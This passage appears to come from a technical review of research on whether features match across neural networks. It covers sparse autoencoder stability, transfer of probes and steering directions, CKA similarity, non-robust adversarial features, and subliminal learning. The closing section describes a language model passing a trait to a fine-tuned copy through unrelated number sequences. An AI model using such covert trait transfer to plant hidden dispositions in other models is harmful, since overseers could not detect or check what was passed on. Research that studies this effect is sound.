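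Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how reproducibility depends on the amount of data. They trained dictionaries on activations from 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million. They matched features using the Hungarian method, which pairs them one-to-one so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions. They did this once for the encoder's directions and once for the dictionary's. Under their strict standard, a feature counted as shared only if both matchings chose the same partner and both similarities were above 0.7.

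The table shows their results for two types of sparse autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B.

| Type | Training tokens | Both matchings choose the same partner | Shared by the strict standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
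| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

By 25 to 50 million tokens, reconstruction was generally very close to the reference, and some other tests of quality showed no steady benefit from more data, but most features still failed the strict standard. Having the same partner in both matchings can be very weak evidence that two features are alike. In one such pair, with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, an automatic description of one feature mentioned cancer and other medical topics, while its partner's mentioned mathematical expressions and code.

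Even the strict figures may overestimate how much independent runs would share. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the feature has the same number in both dictionaries (2782 in one pair, 1507 in the other). That would be very unlikely among thousands of features unless both runs started from the same random weights. Comparing two dictionaries with different starting weights, each trained on 500 million tokens, would show how much of the mismatch remains even with plenty of data.

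Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that recur between runs account for most of what matters for reconstruction and prediction. The unmatched features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface details of the text, but they are not just noise. Together they occupy regions of activation space that do recur, as if each run had drawn different axes in the same region.

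For example, in four dimensions, one dictionary could have an entry along each axis, and another could have the entries (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½). If strengths can be positive or negative, both dictionaries can reconstruct every activation exactly. But every entry in the first has a similarity of at most 0.5 to every entry in the second, so no feature meets the 0.7 standard.

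An unstable dictionary therefore makes it hard to show that two networks differ. If 30% of features match between two networks, and 30% also match between two dictionaries for the same network, then the unmatched 70% are no evidence of a difference. An unstable dictionary also makes it hard to show that two networks share a particular feature, because retraining either dictionary might remove the match. To separate differences between networks from differences between dictionaries, researchers can train several dictionaries on each network, compare match rates within and between networks, and rely only on features that recur. Ognev and colleagues report that three runs with different random starting weights explained the same share of the variance to within 0.003, but this doesn't establish that the runs found the same features.

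### Using one model's probe in another

If two models share a feature, a probe trained on one should work on the other. Kim and colleagues trained probes on activations from four models in their common space and applied them unchanged to a fifth, OLMo. They scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The average AUROC over nine properties was 0.966 on the original models and 0.959 on OLMo.

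A probe can transfer very well between models because both represent a pattern that is spurious for the property it is supposed to detect, so the high scores don't show that the models share features for the named properties. The positive examples for toxicity were toxic online comments and the negative ones were news articles, so a probe could get a perfect score by telling comments from news. The toxicity probe scored 0.999 or 1.000 on every model. Scores for sentiment and emotion, where the positive and negative examples came from the same collection, were between 0.81 and 0.97.

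### Why steering transfers less reliably

Steering (pushing a model's activations along a direction) tests whether a feature has the same effect in another model, not just whether the same inputs activate it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, point out that the best direction for detecting a property may not be the best for changing it.

The earlier example of the lit object shows why. The best probe for the object's brightness subtracts the lighting (x₂) from the total brightness (x₁), so it has the direction (1, −1). But making the object brighter changes only x₁, so it moves the activations along (1, 0). Pushing them along (1, −1) would also make the network respond as if the lighting had dimmed.

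Researchers often steer a model along the mean difference, which is the average activation for positive examples minus the average for negative ones. In a real model, this gives a direction like (1, 0). Sadeghi and Becker found that, for judging true and false answers, steering along the best probe direction had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering along the mean difference.

They then moved both kinds of direction between a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model. They fitted linear maps between the models' activations on neutral text, without using any examples of the properties. If M translates activations from model A to model B, and N translates them from B to A, then

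steering direction in B = M × steering direction in A

probe in B = Nᵀ × probe in A

The transposed map Nᵀ appears because using A's probe on B means translating B's activations into A's space and scoring them there.

They tested two properties, truthfulness and sentiment, across all six ordered pairs of the three models. The moved probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of B's own probe. For example, if B's own probe had an AUROC of 0.97, a moved probe that kept 85% would score 0.90. The moved steering directions kept 44% to 93% of the effect of B's own, measured at a strength that caused a fixed amount of change on unrelated text. The probe kept a larger share than the steering direction in 11 of the 12 comparisons.

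By the criteria Sadeghi and Becker set beforehand, nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive, mostly because steering kept 50% to 80% of its effect. The maps also fitted the test texts less well than neutral text, which could account for some of the loss. The probes' advantage shrinks on a scale that corrects for scores close to the maximum, but it remains in nine of the 12 comparisons. A third property, whether a model can answer a question, followed the same pattern. Moved probes kept 89% to 96% of their performance, while moved steering directions had 30% to 79% of the effect of the model's own direction.

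Averages can hide large differences in how well individual features transfer. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) took directions that change the response language in a small Gemma 2 model and moved them to a larger one. The moved direction worked about as well as the larger model's own for some languages and had almost no effect for others, with few cases in between.

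Features in the shared dictionary were also more consistent across models in their inputs than in their effects. Ognev and colleagues scored how well a description of each feature fitted the text that activated it, and these scores correlated at about 0.92 between models. Scores for faithfulness, which concerns the feature's effect on the output, correlated at only 0.37. They call the functional agreement partial. Steering a shared feature often moved all four models towards the same concept, but steering never worked with features that detect a single token.

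The receiving model strongly influences the result even when researchers move a whole activation. Kim and colleagues took the activation at the last position of a text from the middle of one model, translated it, and put it into another. The second model's next token then matched its own usual choice 72% to 88% of the time, and its agreement with the first model hardly rose. When they moved an activation from Llama to Qwen in a sentence about the model's identity, the output named Qwen. The receiving model could still use its own activations for all earlier positions, so these results don't show how it would behave if the activations at every position came from the other model.

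Shared features might also help researchers choose training data. Li, Wu and colleagues (*Less is Enough*, 2026) generate text that activates features missing from a dataset. They also report that the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families share a feature space, which allows knowledge to move between them. But if the generated text improved a second model, that would be weak evidence that it has the same features as the first, because varied and relevant text can also help models that represent it quite differently.

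### Similar representations and different reasoning

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) looked for cases where similar representations don't lead to similar answers. It compared 14 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness, using CKA, which measures how similarly two layers arrange inputs. The models' representations were more alike on problems that most models got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830), except in mathematics, where the pattern was reversed.

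The models' similarity may not have come from training. Untrained models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones in the same test, so the architecture alone can produce a high score.

Usama and Chang also trained probes on one model to predict whether it would answer correctly, and applied them to the others. The probes were right 66% of the time, slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the information about correctness from the activations changed 1.5% of answers on problems that every model had solved, and 5.5% on problems that at least ten had solved. They conclude that models share this information without using it to answer.

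That seems plausible, but it's weak evidence that the models reason differently. Information about whether a model will succeed, such as how hard the problem looks, differs from information about the solution. Two models could solve a problem by identical steps and both be unaffected by losing the first kind of information. There were also only five problems that all 14 models solved.

They also report that CKA fell from 0.875 in the layers before a probe could predict correctness to 0.274 in the layers after it. But in another comparison they give 0.917 for deep layers, so the size of the drop seems to depend heavily on the choice of layers. Late layers also prepare the next token, so they might differ between two models that did the same reasoning but begin their answers with different words.

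### Imperceptible patterns that networks share

A feature that matches across two networks and has the same effect in both might still depend on a pattern that a person wouldn't count as relevant. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and others showed this with adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly to make a network give a wrong answer.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" reports an experiment in which researchers chose a new class at random for each training image and adjusted its pixels, by amounts too small for a person to notice, until a trained network assigned it to that class. They then relabeled the image with the new class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labeled "cat", so to a person nearly all the labels were wrong. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on normal images with normal labels.

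In a stricter version, the new label was always the next class in a fixed order, so every dog image was labeled "frog". A network that relied on the visible dog would classify normal dog images as frogs and score close to zero. The table gives accuracy on normal test images.

| Training images and labels | CIFAR-10 (ten classes) | ImageNet, grouped into nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3% | 96.6% |
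| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Only the imperceptible change in the altered images matched the new labels, so the new network must have learned patterns from it that also occur in normal images. Ilyas and others call these patterns non-robust features. They predict the class in normal images, but a tiny change to the pixels can reverse them.

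An adversarial example made for one network often fools another, and shared features may explain why. Networks trained on similar data learn many of the same imperceptible patterns, so an alteration that reverses a pattern for one network would reverse it for the others. Researchers tested this explanation by training five architectures on images altered using a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50, though five is a small sample.

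The patterns are relevant if the only change that counts is a new set of photographs from the same source, because they still predict the answer, but they are spurious if small changes to the pixels count too. The networks share the patterns in both cases, so finding the same feature in a second network would not help decide which changes should count.

Several responses in 2019 narrowed the conclusion. Preetum Nakkiran made adversarial examples that fooled their target network but did not transfer to others, and networks trained on them learned nothing useful about normal images. So some adversarial examples exploit quirks of a single network instead of patterns in the data. Gabriel Goh found that in the version with random labels, some of the accuracy could come from patterns that survive small changes, because the alterations had added faint traces of them. The version with shifted labels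 has less of this problem, because its visible patterns favour the wrong answer.

Eric Wallace trained a network only on unaltered images that another network had misclassified, using the mistaken answers as labels. The second network still classified about half of normal CIFAR-10 images correctly. He argues that the wrong labels convey information about the first network, which the second learns to imitate. The result shows that learning from wrong labels does not require adversarial alterations, though it doesn't rule out useful imperceptible patterns.

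In 2023, Ang Li and others tested non-robust features in networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in missing parts of images, and found the features much less useful there than in ordinary classification. The agreement that Ilyas and others found may therefore depend on the networks having learned in similar ways. If so, it is weaker evidence that any successful network would find the same patterns.

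### A trait passed on through noise

Two networks can also share features because they started from the same weights. In 2025, Alex Cloud and others instructed a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers unrelated to owls. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the numbers. The copy named owls as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. The effect generally did not appear when the two models started from different weights.

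An experiment with handwritten digits shows the mechanism more clearly. The researchers gave a small network ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained one copy, the teacher, to classify digits using only the ten digit outputs. Its extra outputs also changed, because they depend on the same hidden layers.

They then trained a second copy with the original starting weights, the student, to reproduce only the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student never trained on digit images or labels. When the researchers tested its ten digit outputs on real digits, it was right more than half the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Students with different starting weights did not show the effect.

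A short calculation explains why the starting weights matter. Let δ be the small change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let J contain the rates at which the extra outputs change with each weight. The teacher's extra outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. One step of gradient descent on the squared difference changes the student's weights by

η JᵀJδ

where η is the size of the step. The product of this change with δ is η‖Jδ‖², which can't be negative. To a first approximation, the student therefore moves towards the teacher or sideways, but never away from it, whatever images it trains on. If δ was a step that reduced the teacher's errors on digits, the student's step can't increase its own errors, and will usually reduce them. Cloud and others prove a version of this for a single small step. The argument fails if the student has different starting weights, because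 its J is then different from the teacher's.

In an even smaller network, a student can match the teacher's extra output without matching its main output. A hidden unit computes wx, the main output is a × wx, and the extra output is b × wx. Training changes only w, which starts at 0, while a and b stay fixed. The teacher has a = b = 1 and learns w = 1 because the correct main output is x. A student with the same a and b, trained to match the teacher's extra output on random values of x, also learns w = 1 and gets the main output right. A student with a = −1 and b = 1 matches the extra output just as well, but its main output is −x, which is wrong for every x except 0.

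The student in the digit experiment learned to recognize digits as its teacher could, but it can't have found the patterns for digits in its own training images, which were noise. Many language models are fine-tuned from a common ancestor, so a feature that two of them share may come from that ancestor. A match is evidence that two networks each found the same pattern in their data only if the networks had different starting weights.
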